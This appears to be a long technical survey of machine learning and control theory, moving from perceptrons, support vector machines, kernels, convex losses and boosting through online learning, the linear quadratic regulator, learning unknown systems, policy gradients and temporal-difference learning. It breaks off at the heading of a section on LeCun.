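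### What a linear classifier cannot represent

The rule XOR, or "exclusive or", gives +1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and −1 otherwise. No linear classifier can represent it. To get (1, 0) and (0, 1) right, a classifier needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. To get (0, 0) and (1, 1) right, it needs b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, which contradicts the first result.

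Adding the feature x₁x₂ removes the difficulty. The expression x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − ½ has the right sign at all four points and is linear in its parameters. Rosenblatt's machines also had a layer of fixed features in front of the trained weights. According to Cortes and Vapnik's *Support-Vector Networks* (1995), he trained only the output unit's weights because nobody then had an algorithm for adjusting all the weights of such a network.

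In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert examined what a perceptron with fixed features can compute. They proved that it can compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s among the inputs is odd, only if at least one feature depends on every input. XOR is the two-input case. A perceptron whose features each look at a small part of an image therefore cannot compute parity, however long it trains. Novikoff's theorem does not apply to such a problem because the margin it requires does not exist. Minsky and Papert also doubted that networks with several trained layers would do better, but they did not prove this. Many histories connect the book with the decline of neural network research in the 1970s.

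### Support vector machines

The perceptron stops at the first boundary that separates the examples, which may pass very close to some of them. A support vector machine instead finds the boundary with the largest margin. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it is, so one may choose the scale at which the nearest examples satisfy y(w·x + b) = 1. Their distance from the boundary is then 1/‖w‖, and the largest margin belongs to the shortest w. The problem becomes

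minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

This is a convex quadratic programme, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Its solution is unique, and a duality gap can certify the result. For the two examples above, the solution is w = (0.8, 0.4) and b = −1, with a margin of about 1.12, compared with 1 for the perceptron's final boundary.

The margin also limits the effect of small disturbances, since neither of these two inputs can change class unless it moves by at least 1.12. Recht's *The Linearization Principle* treats margin as the stability of a linear model under perturbations, and uses it to explain why some models that fit their training data perfectly do badly on new data. If two nearly identical points have opposite labels, w must be very long to separate them, which makes the margin tiny. Recht added in 2018 that deep networks had no equally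 clean definition of margin.

The examples that lie exactly at the margin are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary. Removing any other example and retraining gives the same classifier, which still gets the removed example right. Only support vectors can therefore be misclassified when left out of training. Cortes and Vapnik state a bound for separable data based on this idea. The expected error rate on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. They found a ratio as low as 0.03 on a practical problem. The number of features does not appear in the bound, and their classifier generalised well with a billion features.

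Real data often contain examples on the wrong side of every reasonable boundary. Cortes and Vapnik therefore let each example fall short of its constraint by an amount ξᵢ ≥ 0 and add a penalty proportional to the sum of ξᵢ^σ. With σ close to 0, every shortfall costs about the same, so the penalty roughly counts errors, and the problem is in general NP-complete. They chose σ = 1, the smallest exponent at which the penalty is convex. The standard form of the method today minimises

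½‖w‖² + C × the sum of max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

where C sets the price of a shortfall. The terms of the sum are hinge losses, now with the scale built into w.

### Kernels

A support vector machine can draw curved boundaries if it receives features such as squares and products of the inputs. The obstacle is their number. According to Cortes and Vapnik, polynomials of degree four or five in 200 inputs can need a billion features. However, both the training problem and the finished classifier use feature vectors only through their dot products, and a simple formula can often supply these directly. For two inputs,

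(u·v)² = u₁²v₁² + 2u₁u₂v₁v₂ + u₂²v₂²,

which is the dot product of the feature vectors (u₁², √2·u₁u₂, u₂²) and (v₁², √2·v₁v₂, v₂²). A function K(u, v) that equals a dot product of features is a kernel. With 200 inputs, the kernel (u·v + 1)⁵ takes about 200 multiplications and never constructs the features.

The trained classifier has the form

f(x) = a₁y₁K(x₁, x) + … + aₙyₙK(xₙ, x) + b,

where a₁ to aₙ are zero or positive, and zero for every example that is not a support vector. Finding them is again a quadratic programme, with one unknown per training example however many features the kernel implies. It stays convex because a matrix of dot products has no negative eigenvalues. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik introduced this use of kernels in 1992. Cortes and Vapnik used it to train polynomial boundaries of up to degree seven on images of handwritten characters with 256 inputs.

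The method requires choosing the kernel, and so the features, before training. That choice can greatly affect test error. In *what can deep learning learn from linear regression?*, Recht fitted the labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a Gaussian kernel, whose value falls off with the distance between two inputs. The test error was 46% on the raw pixels and 16% when the images first passed through a layer of 32,000 random filters. Both fits reproduced the training labels exactly, so optimisation cannot explain the gap.

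### Convex substitutes for counting errors

A classifier can compute a number f(x) and use its sign to predict a label y, which is +1 or −1. The product m = y·f(x) is then positive when the prediction is right, and the error count is the number of examples with m ≤ 0. As a function of the weights, this count is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide a search. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, the perceptron or linear programming can still find one. When every linear classifier makes errors, finding one that makes the fewest is NP-complete.

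If the loss φ(m) is convex and f is linear in its parameters, then φ(m) is also convex in those parameters, so methods for convex optimisation apply. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) and the exponential loss e^(−m) are never less than the error count, so a low average loss guarantees a low error rate on the same examples.

That leaves open whether the classifier with the lowest loss is also the one with the fewest errors. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, settled the matter under one important condition, that f may be any function at all. Call the difference between f's error rate on new data and the lowest rate that any function can achieve its excess error, and define excess loss in the same way from the expected value of φ. Then, for every source of data and every f,

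ψ(excess error) ≤ excess loss,

where ψ is a function that depends only on φ. No larger ψ would make this true in all cases.

| Convex loss | ψ(θ) | Largest excess error at an excess loss of 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − m) | θ | 0.02 |
| Squared hinge, max(0, 1 − m)² | θ² | 0.14 |
| Exponential, e^(−m) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.20 |

For a convex φ, driving the excess loss to zero always drives the excess error to zero if φ has a derivative at 0 and that derivative is negative. No other convex loss has this property. The reason is visible at a single input. Let p be the probability that its label is +1, and z the classifier's output there. The expected loss is

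pφ(z) + (1 − p)φ(−z),

with slope (2p − 1)φ′(0) at z = 0. If p is above ½ and φ′(0) is negative, the expected loss falls as z moves up from 0. Being convex, it must have its lowest values at positive z, so minimising it gives the likelier label.

Bartlett and colleagues also give a convex, decreasing loss that fails the test. It equals e^(−2m) for m ≤ 0 and e^(−m) for m > 0, so it has a corner at 0. For an input whose label is +1 with probability 0.4, the expected loss is lowest at an output of 0, which corresponds to neither label.

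Minimising a convex loss can be as good as minimising errors directly, given enough data and a rich enough class of functions. In 2006 Bartlett and colleagues wrote that convex methods had largely displaced neural networks in machine learning.

### Random label noise and boosting

A linear classifier cannot compute every function, so the condition in Bartlett and colleagues' theorem may fail. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) shows how bad the result can be when it does. Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple base classifiers. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, in 1997. It lowers the exponential loss by adjusting one voting weight at a time.

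Long and Servedio's theorem covers every convex, non-increasing loss that has a continuous derivative, has a negative slope at 0 and tends to 0 as the margin m grows. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists the losses of AdaBoost, MadaBoost and LogitBoost as examples. The theorem does not cover the hinge loss, whose derivative is discontinuous at its corner. For each covered loss and any noise rate strictly between 0 and one half, Long and Servedio construct four training examples that a linear vote classifies perfectly. If each label then flips at random at that rate, the vote that minimises the expected loss misclassifies two of the four examples.

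The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), which LogitBoost uses, shows the mechanism. All four examples have the true label +1, two of them are identical, and the base classifiers simply return the two coordinates. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. Solving for the minimum gives the weights (2.45, 9.27) and these outputs:

| Example | Copies | Output with weights (1, 0) | Output at the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
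| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2.45 |
| (0.02, −0.02) | 2 | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| (0.02, 0.1) | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

At this noise rate, an output of about 2.2 would minimise the expected logistic loss of each example on its own. The first weight alone sets the output at (1, 0), and raising it far above 2.2 would make the loss on the wrong labels there very large. But a first weight of 2.2 gives the other examples outputs of only about 0.04. Each unit of the second weight adds 0.1 to the output at (0.02, 0.1) and subtracts only 0.02 at each copy of (0.02, −0.02), so the total loss falls as the second weight grows, and it is still falling when the two copies become misclassified.

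Neither stopping training early nor limiting the total voting weight prevents the failure. Long and Servedio explain that their result is compatible with Bartlett and colleagues' theorem and similar ones because a linear vote cannot take arbitrary values at each point. A function that can do so could output 2.2 at all four examples and make no errors, while a linear vote must make either a few errors with large losses or many with small losses.

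Researchers disagreed about the cause of the failure, which many attributed to the convexity of the loss. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) proposes a non-convex loss, and *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) gives experimental evidence that BrownBoost, which uses such a loss, copes with noisy labels. With a non-convex loss, however, a local minimum is no longer guaranteed to be global. In *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), Mansour, Nock and Williamson instead attribute the failure to the linear vote. They designed a boosting algorithm that can build several types of model from the same convex losses. On Long and Servedio's data, the algorithm fails when it builds a linear vote, but it learns the best possible predictor at any noise level below one half when it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers.

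The table above supports Mansour and colleagues, since the logistic loss would select the right answer if the model could express the right outputs. Their experiment does not fix the linear vote, though. For a model that is linear in its parameters, convexity guarantees that training finds the lowest loss, and in this example the classifier with the lowest loss is no better than a coin toss. Long and Servedio choose the data after fixing the loss and the noise rate, so their theorem does not show how often this happens in practice. However, AdaBoost's sensitivity to noisy labels was already well known from experiments.

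### Regret against any sequence

The guarantees about new data in this section assume that the examples are independent draws from one source. That assumption is doubtful for a spam filter, for instance, because senders change their messages to get past the filter. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) studied a setting without this assumption, now usually called online convex optimisation, which is also the setting of the counterexample to Adam. In each round, the algorithm chooses a point in a convex set, such as the weights of a filter, before it receives that round's convex loss function. It then takes a gradient step on that function.

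As the proof for functions with corners showed, gradient descent with step size D/(G√T) has a limited regret (its total loss minus that of the best fixed point in hindsight). If no two permitted points are more than D apart and no gradient is longer than G,

regret after T rounds ≤ DG√T,

which with D = G = 1 and T = 10,000 means a total regret of at most 100 and an average regret of at most 0.01. For the step size D/(G√t), which does not depend on T, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a bound of 1.5·DG√T, or 150 in the example.

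In each round, the proof uses only the convexity of the current loss function and the change in the squared distance from the algorithm's point to the best fixed point. The best fixed point is the same in every round, so the intermediate distances cancel when the rounds are added up, regardless of the loss functions. The bound therefore requires no assumption about the source of the losses. It holds even if an adversary who knows the algorithm picks each loss function after seeing the algorithm's point for that round.

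Suppose the permitted points w run from −½ to ½ and each round's loss is either w or −w. If the loss is w in 6,000 rounds and −w in 4,000, in any order, the best fixed point is −½, with a total loss of −1,000. Gradient descent guarantees a total loss of −900 or lower, a regret of at most 100. No algorithm could guarantee a much smaller regret. If fair coin tosses choose the signs in all 10,000 rounds, every algorithm has an expected total loss of 0, while the best fixed point has a total loss of about −40 on average, so for any algorithm, some sequence of losses causes a regret of at least about 40.

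Convexity of the permitted set matters as much as convexity of the losses. Suppose an algorithm must pick one of two options each round by a fixed rule. An adversary who knows the rule can assign a loss of 1 to the option it is about to pick and 0 to the other. After T rounds the algorithm has lost T, but one of the options has lost at most T/2, so the regret is at least T/2. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) attributes this impossibility result to Thomas Cover. Choosing at random avoids this problem, provided the adversary cannot foresee the draws. The algorithm then chooses from a convex set of probabilities over the options, and the expected loss is linear in those probabilities. For A options with losses between 0 and 1, the exponential weights method keeps the expected regret below √(2T log A), which is about 215 for ten options and 10,000 rounds. If the algorithm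 observes only the loss of the option it picked, the corresponding bound is about 960.

A regret bound can also yield a guarantee about new data. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) covers the conversion, which requires the examples to be drawn independently. Without that assumption, low regret means only that the algorithm did nearly as well as the best fixed choice, which may be poor. If the four XOR examples arrive in rotation, the best linear classifier has an average hinge loss of 1, the same as outputting 0 for every input. An average regret of 0.01 then guarantees only that the average loss is at most 1.01.

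Regret also takes the sequence of losses as given. When someone steers a vehicle, each action changes the vehicle's position and therefore the later losses. A different fixed choice would have led to different losses, so low regret on the observed sequence does not show that the algorithm did nearly as well as that choice would have.

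## Control of linear systems, 1960 to 2020

Control theory deals with problems in which each action affects later losses. Its standard model is the linear dynamical system, here with a term for random noise:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t),

where x(t) is now the state, u(t) the control input and w(t) the noise. An engineer who knows the matrices A and B can calculate the best way to control the system. Rudolf Kalman laid much of the groundwork around 1960. Most of the bounds for unknown A and B and a limited amount of data date from the 2010s.

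### Stability and Lyapunov's certificate

Without control or noise, the state after t steps is Aᵗx(0). The system is stable if this tends to zero for every initial state x(0). If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ, then Aᵗv = λᵗv, which tends to zero exactly when |λ| < 1. If the eigenvectors span the space, every initial state is a combination of them. Otherwise, powers of t also appear in Aᵗ, but when |λ| < 1, λᵗ shrinks faster than those powers grow. In both cases, the system is stable exactly when every eigenvalue of A has absolute value less than 1.

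Eigenvalues describe only the long-run behavior of a linear system. Suppose each step replaces x₁ by 0.5x₁ + 10x₂ and x₂ by 0.5x₂. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the state eventually decays to zero, but from (0, 1) it first goes to (10, 0.5), (10, 0.25) and (7.5, 0.125). If x₁ were a vehicle's distance from the center of its lane, this temporary growth could take it off the road.

A method that goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov in the 1890s proves stability by finding a quantity that falls at every step. For a linear system, it is enough to look for a symmetric matrix P and the quantity V(x) = xᵀPx. Writing M ≻ 0 when all eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix M are positive, the conditions are

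P ≻ 0 and P − AᵀPA ≻ 0.

The first condition makes V positive everywhere except at zero, and the second makes V fall at every step by at least a fixed percentage, so the state tends to zero. In the example, V = x₁² + 200x₂² satisfies both conditions. Its values along the path above are 200, 150, 112.5 and 59.4, even though the state at first moves away from zero. Conversely, if A is stable, the sum I + AᵀA + (Aᵀ)²A² + … converges to a matrix P that meets both conditions, so every stable linear system has a certificate.

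For a given A, both conditions are linear in P, so any weighted average of two valid matrices P is also valid. Finding a valid P is therefore a convex feasibility problem, which interior-point methods can solve. Anyone can check the resulting P without trusting the solver.

For a single matrix A, computing the eigenvalues would work just as well. The certificate is more useful when the system can change. Suppose one rule sends (x₁, x₂) to (10x₂, 0) and another sends it to (0, 10x₁). Either rule alone brings every state to zero in two steps, but alternating them, starting with the second, takes (1, 0) to (0, 10) and then to (100, 0). A single P that satisfied the second condition for both matrices would rule out this growth for any order of switching, so no such P exists here.

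Engineers can also use the certificate to design a controller. With the control u = −Kx, the state follows x(t+1) = (A − BK)x(t), and the task is to find a K that makes A − BK stable. The conditions on K and P together are not convex, because they multiply the unknowns. The substitution X = P⁻¹ and Z = KX turns them into the requirement that the block matrix

| | |
| --- | --- |
| X | AX − BZ |
| (AX − BZ)ᵀ | X |

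has only positive eigenvalues. This is linear in X and Z, and K = ZX⁻¹ recovers the controller. As with the two-layer network (uv − 1)², convexity depends on the choice of parameters.

### The linear quadratic regulator

Many controllers may stabilise the same system. To choose among them, the linear quadratic regulator assigns each step the cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q penalises distance from the target state 0 and R penalises effort. Leaving out noise for the moment, the best controller minimises the sum of these costs over all future steps. The derivation goes as follows:

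1. Suppose the lowest possible total cost from state x is xᵀPx, for some matrix P.
2. Choosing u costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu now and leaves a cost of (Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu) for the future.
3. The sum is a convex quadratic function of u. Setting its gradient to zero gives u = −Kx with K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.
4. With this u, the sum must equal xᵀPx for every x. That gives the Riccati equation, P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

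If some controller stabilises the system, and Q ≻ 0 and R ≻ 0, the equation has exactly one solution with P ≻ 0. If we start from P = Q and repeatedly replace P with the value of the right side, P converges to this solution.

In a system with a single state variable, A = 1.2, B = 1 and Q = R = 1, the state grows by 20% per step without control. The Riccati equation becomes P = 1 + 1.44P/(1 + P). Starting from P = 1, repeated substitution gives 1.72, 1.91, 1.945 and so on, converging to about 1.952. The gain is K = 1.2P/(1 + P), or about 0.79, so the controlled system multiplies its state by 1.2 − 0.79, or about 0.41, at each step. Noise does not change the best gain. With noise of variance 1, the average cost per step is P, about 1.95.

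The solution P is also a Lyapunov matrix for the controlled system. At every step, the remaining cost falls by the cost of that step, which is positive unless the state is zero. This proves that the optimal controller stabilizes the system from every starting state.

### When the model is wrong

That proof covers only the A and B used in the calculation. Suppose the true A is 2.0 and the engineer used 1.2. With the gain of 0.79, the state is then multiplied by about 1.21 at each step and grows more than sixfold in ten steps. A gain of 1.62, which the Riccati equation gives for A = 2.0, would have reduced the factor to 0.38. The controller for A = 1.2 works for any true A between about −0.21 and 1.79, but the engineer cannot tell from the calculation whether the true value lies outside this range.

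A linear model is also wrong when the true system is nonlinear. Engineers often approximate a nonlinear system with a linear one near a target state. If the approximation is stable, the true system is also stable for starts close enough to the target. For example, the rule x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + x(t)³ has the stable linear approximation x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) near zero. From 0.7 the true system returns to zero, but from 0.8 it goes to 0.91, then 1.21, and grows without limit.

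An optimal regulator that observes the full state and acts in continuous time remains stable as long as the control has more than half its assumed effect. Michael Safonov and Michael Athans extended this guarantee to systems with several inputs in 1977. In discrete time, the error a regulator can tolerate depends on the problem. The regulator for A = 1.2 is stable if the true effect is between about 0.25 and 2.77 times the assumed one.

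Engineers often have only noisy measurements of part of the state. A Kalman filter then estimates the state by running the model alongside the real system and correcting the estimate after each measurement. If the noise is Gaussian, applying the regulator's gain to this estimate is optimal, and engineers call the combination linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that LQG control does not guarantee the regulator's tolerance.

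His proof is a continuous-time example with two state variables and one measurement. Let q be the cost weight on the state and σ the intensity of the noise that drives the system. The regulator's gains all equal f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter's all equal d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the control has m times its assumed effect, stability requires both

1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0.

Both conditions hold at m = 1. With q = σ = 60, f and d are both 10, and the system becomes unstable if the control is more than 1% stronger or more than 8% weaker than assumed. As q and σ grow, both tolerances shrink towards zero.

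Doyle pointed out that engineers had often used smaller control costs and larger assumed noise as ad hoc ways to make a design less sensitive, but in his example these changes reduce the margins. Some LQG designs tolerate large errors, but optimality alone does not ensure this, so designers have to test each one.

### Learning an unknown linear system

If A and B are unknown, an engineer can estimate them from experiments, but the estimates will contain errors. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, worked out how much data is enough. Their method has four steps:

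1. Start the system at zero N times and feed it random Gaussian inputs for T steps. Each such run is a rollout.
2. Choose the matrices Â and B̂ that best predict each next state from the present state and input. The prediction is linear in the entries of both matrices, so this is a convex least-squares problem.
3. Find limits ε_A and ε_B on the errors in Â and B̂.
4. Design a controller that stabilises every system within those limits.

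The mathematical difficulty in the third step is that successive states of one rollout depend on each other. Dean and colleagues avoid it in their proof by using only the last transition of each rollout. With n state variables, p inputs, and standard deviations σ_w for the noise and σ_u for the inputs, the error in B̂ is then at most

16(σ_w/σ_u)·√((n + 2p)·log(36/δ)/N)

with probability at least 1 − δ, provided N is at least 8(n + p) + 16 log(4/δ). For Â the bound has the same form, but σ_u gives way to a measure of how strongly inputs and noise together move the state in the direction that is hardest to excite.

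The dependence on N, n and p looks right, but the constants are far too large for practical use. For three states, three inputs, σ_w = σ_u and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 in B̂ takes about 1.5 million rollouts. Dean and colleagues therefore suggest a bootstrap for everyday use, which repeatedly simulates new data from the fitted model and refits, then measures how much the new fits vary. In their simulations, the bootstrap bounds were about twice the true errors. They recommend the proved bounds for critical systems.

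The design in the fourth step treats the model's errors as an extra disturbance. Suppose the controlled model amplifies disturbances by a factor of at most h. If h times the size of the errors is below 1, the disturbance they feed back dies out, and the true system is stable. In the scalar example, h is 1/(1 − 0.41), about 1.68, so the test allows an error in A of up to 0.59. A true value of 2.0 is an error of 0.8, which exceeds this limit.

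Finding a controller that passes this test at low cost looks like a non-convex problem, because the effect of a disturbance after k steps involves powers of A − BK. Dean and colleagues use a method called System Level Synthesis, which makes the effects themselves the unknowns. Let Φₓ(k) and Φᵤ(k) be the matrices that give the effect of a disturbance on the state and the control k steps later. They have to satisfy

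Φₓ(1) = I and Φₓ(k+1) = AΦₓ(k) + BΦᵤ(k),

which is linear in the unknowns. The design uses the estimates Â and B̂ in these equations and requires the amplified error to stay below some limit c < 1. For each c the problem is convex, so only a one-dimensional search over c remains.

The resulting controller stabilises the true system whenever the error limits are correct. If K* is the best gain for the true system and h* the amplification it produces, the relative excess cost is at most

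5(ε_A + ε_B‖K*‖)h*,

provided that (ε_A + ε_B‖K*‖)h* is at most 1/5. Both errors shrink like 1/√N, and so does the excess. Nobody can evaluate this bound beforehand, since K* and h* depend on the unknown system, but the stability test needs only the estimates and their error limits.

Dean and colleagues showed how the extra caution can help by simulating a slightly unstable system with three state variables and a heavy penalty on control effort. After 60 rollouts, the controller that treated the estimates as exact stabilised the true system in only about 80 of 100 trials. In a one-variable version with the same penalties and A = 1.01, the optimal controller multiplies the state by about 0.97 at each step, so an error of 0.033 in A can destabilise the system. Nothing in the ordinary design calculation revealed the failures, whereas the designer can tell when the errors are too large for the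 robust method because its calculation then has no solution. When the ordinary controller did stabilise the system, it often performed better on the control objective than the robust one.

In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) analyzed certainty equivalence, which means designing the controller as if the estimates of the system's two matrices were exact. They proved that if both estimates are within ε of the truth and ε is small enough, the excess cost is at most a constant times ε². With N rollouts, the excess cost therefore falls like 1/N instead of 1/√N.

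The square arises because the cost is flat near its minimum. An error of size ε in the model produces an error of about that size in the gain, and the excess cost grows as the square of the gain's error. In the scalar example with noise of variance 1, where the true value of A is 1.2, estimating A as 1.3 raises the average cost by 0.029, while estimating it as 1.21 raises it by only 0.0003.

However, the guarantee applies only when ε is much smaller, and how small depends on the system. Mania and colleagues use a simple example to show that no single threshold works for every system. If A = 1 and B is tiny, an estimate of B = 0 is nearly correct, but control has no effect in the estimated model, so no controller can stabilise it. They also prove an ε² bound for LQG control. This is compatible with Doyle's result because the constants in their bound depend on how much error the particular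 system tolerates.

An algorithm can also learn while it controls the system. Its regret after T steps is its total cost minus T times the average cost of the best controller. This definition accounts for the effect of actions on later states, because it compares the algorithm with the best controller running throughout. To keep learning, the algorithm adds random exploration of variance s² to its control inputs, which raises the total cost by about Ts². The model error is about 1/(s√T), so by the quadratic bound the imperfect gain adds about 1/s² over the T steps. The sum is smallest when s² is about 1/√T, which gives a regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. With the earlier bound, which was linear in the model error, the same argument had given a weaker regret bound of order T^(2/3).

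### Searching for the gain directly

Many reinforcement-learning methods, which learn to act from trial and reward, work without a model and adjust the controller's parameters by following the gradient of the total cost. For the linear quadratic regulator, this is gradient descent on the total cost C(K), which is not convex in K. The two earlier rules that send (x₁, x₂) to (10x₂, 0) and to (0, 10x₁) give a counterexample. If A and B are both the identity matrix, one gain produces the first rule and another the second, and both have finite cost. The average of the two gains produces (5x₂, 5x₁), which multiplies the state (1, 1) by 5 at every step, so its cost is infinite.

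Gradient descent nevertheless finds the best gain, as Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved. They show that for some number λ and every stabilising gain K,

C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ‖∇C(K)‖².

Strongly convex functions satisfy the same inequality, and the proof that gradient descent reduces the gap to the minimum by a fixed fraction at each step uses only this inequality and smoothness. Fazel and colleagues derive the inequality by comparing the controllers K and K* one step at a time. Whenever K has a higher cost than K*, some of the actions K would take along the trajectory of K* could be improved. The gradient at K is then nonzero, so every gain with a zero gradient is optimal.

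Smoothness was harder to prove, because C(K) rises to infinity as K approaches the edge of the stabilising set, so no single number L limits how fast its gradient changes. Fazel and colleagues prove that with a small enough step size, the gain never leaves that set. They also analyse a faster update, one version of which replaces K with the best gain for the current controller's cost-to-go. On the scalar example, starting from a gain of 0.3, this version lowers the cost from 5.74 to 2.11 and then to 1.954, close to the minimum of 1.952.

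The theorem also covers the case where A and B are unknown. The algorithm then tries small random changes to K, simulates the system with each, and estimates the gradient from the resulting costs. The number of simulations it needs is at most polynomial in the relevant quantities, though Fazel and colleagues did not try to find the best such bound.

This assumes that the starting states vary in every direction, since otherwise part of K may have no effect on the cost. It also assumes that the search starts from a gain that already stabilises the system, since otherwise the cost is infinite and has no gradient. This second requirement can be awkward, because finding a stabilising gain may be the purpose of learning. For the scalar system, the search could not start from K = 0.

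Discounting is one way to avoid needing a stabilising initial K. Multiplying the cost at step t by gᵗ has the same effect as multiplying A and B by √g, so for A = 1.2, even K = 0 has a finite cost when g is below 0.69. The search can start at K = 0 with such a g, then raise g gradually. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) treats the learning problem without a stabilising start. *Policy Gradient Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) extends the convergence claim to systems close to the linear quadratic case, which still falls far short of covering arbitrary nonlinear systems.

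### Linear estimates of value

Other reinforcement-learning methods first estimate the value of each state, which is the expected sum of future rewards under a given way of acting. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for some γ < 1. The regulator's cost-to-go xᵀPx is such a value with its sign reversed, and it is linear in the entries of P. In general, a linear estimate has the form V(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a fixed list of features of state s and w is the list of weights to learn.

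Temporal-difference learning updates the weights after each transition from a state s to a state s′ with reward r:

w ← w + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))φ(s).

The update moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′). It resembles a gradient step on a squared error, but it omits the gradient of the target, which also depends on w. The method is therefore not gradient descent on any fixed objective, so convexity cannot guarantee that it converges.

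John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 1997 that it does converge if the transitions come from the process under evaluation itself, given suitably decreasing step sizes and features that do not duplicate each other. On average an update changes w by α(b − Mw), for a fixed vector b and matrix M. The error in w thus behaves like a linear dynamical system with matrix I − αM, and for small α this is stable if wᵀMw is positive for every nonzero w. Writing E for the average over transitions,

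wᵀMw = E[V(s)²] − γE[V(s)V(s′)].

When states are sampled in proportion to how often the process visits them, V(s) and V(s′) have the same average square. E[V(s)V(s′)] is then at most E[V(s)²], so wᵀMw is at least (1 − γ)E[V(s)²]. The final estimate may still be poor, because its error is only guaranteed to be at most 1/(1 − γ) times that of the best linear estimate, or ten times for γ = 0.9.

Leemon Baird had shown two years earlier that the weights can otherwise grow without limit, even when the features can represent the true values exactly. In his counterexample, the algorithm updates all states equally often, while the process itself soon settles in one of them.

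A two-state example shows the mechanism. Let state 1 lead to state 2, let state 2 lead back to itself, and let all rewards be zero. With features 1 and 2, the estimated values are w and 2w, so w = 0 gives the correct values. For a discount factor γ = 0.9 and a step size α = 0.1, an update at state 1 multiplies w by 1.08, and an update at state 2 multiplies it by 0.96. Alternating between them multiplies w by about 1.037 per pair, so any nonzero w diverges. An algorithm that followed the process would update at state 1 once and then only at state 2, so w would shrink toward zero.

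Both results use a linear model, but they differ in where the transitions come from. This matters in practice because many reinforcement-learning systems reuse transitions recorded under earlier policies so that they need less new data. Baird proposed gradient descent on the squared difference between V(s) and its expected target. This squared difference is convex for linear estimates, so the method does not diverge at a suitable step size.

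### Recht's linear test

Failures like Baird's suggest trying a learning method on linear problems first. In 2018, a few months after he and Ali Rahimi called for more rigour in machine learning, Recht stated this idea as the "linearization principle": a method that behaves wildly on linear models will also behave wildly on complex nonlinear ones. He argued that a method must succeed on linear models to be broadly useful, though he did not think such success was sufficient for understanding machine learning. For reinforcement learning, he proposed the linear quadratic regulator with unknown A and B as the test problem.

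One of his examples was the optimiser Adam. He and several colleagues had found that it gave higher test error than plain gradient descent on neural networks, but they could not tell why from the benchmarks. They could calculate exactly which solution Adam would reach on linear models with more parameters than examples. They constructed data on which gradient descent generalised perfectly and Adam did no better than random guessing.

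Adam fails on the linear losses of Reddi and colleagues but works for very large networks, which is also a reason not to take the principle too literally. It is a rule of thumb, and how much weight it deserves depends on whether the linear test resembles the problems the method will be used on.

Recht and two of his students also studied how well linear controllers could perform on nonlinear problems. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained controllers that multiply a robot's state by a fixed matrix. Their method perturbs the matrix at random, compares the rewards, and moves towards the better perturbations. They tested it on standard simulations of legged robots learning to move forward, on which other researchers had been training neural networks.

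A basic version reached the usual reward thresholds on five of these tasks but failed on the humanoid, the most complicated robot. Rescaling the state variables to comparable sizes fixed the failure, and ignoring the least rewarding perturbations improved performance on other tasks. The final method used as little simulated data as the best published methods and at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competing methods. It also found a nearly optimal controller for a difficult linear quadratic regulator problem with unknown dynamics.

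These results show that the benchmarks did not require neural networks, but they are much weaker evidence about real robots. The simulator smooths the contact between foot and ground, which is much of what makes walking difficult, and some of the best-scoring gaits looked unlikely to work on a real machine. Results also varied widely with the random seed, and on the humanoid task training was slow for almost a quarter of the seeds. Because the robots' dynamics were nonlinear, the linear controllers had no stability guarantee from a Riccati equation or Lyapunov matrix, and a high reward was the only evidence that the robots would stay upright.

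## Training networks without convexity, 1989 to 2018

Rosenblatt trained only the last layer of his perceptrons because he had no method for adjusting the others. Backpropagation, which became widely known in the mid-1980s, made it possible to train all the layers together by gradient descent. It computes the gradient of the objective with respect to every weight by applying the chain rule backwards from the output, layer by layer. But the objective is not convex, finding the best weights is NP-complete even for some tiny networks, and nobody could predict whether a training run would succeed. By the early 2000s most machine-learning researchers preferred support vector machines, boosting and other convex methods. A minority kept training networks without a guarantee, and much of the later theory is an attempt to explain why this worked as often as it did.

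### LeCun's case against insisting on convexity

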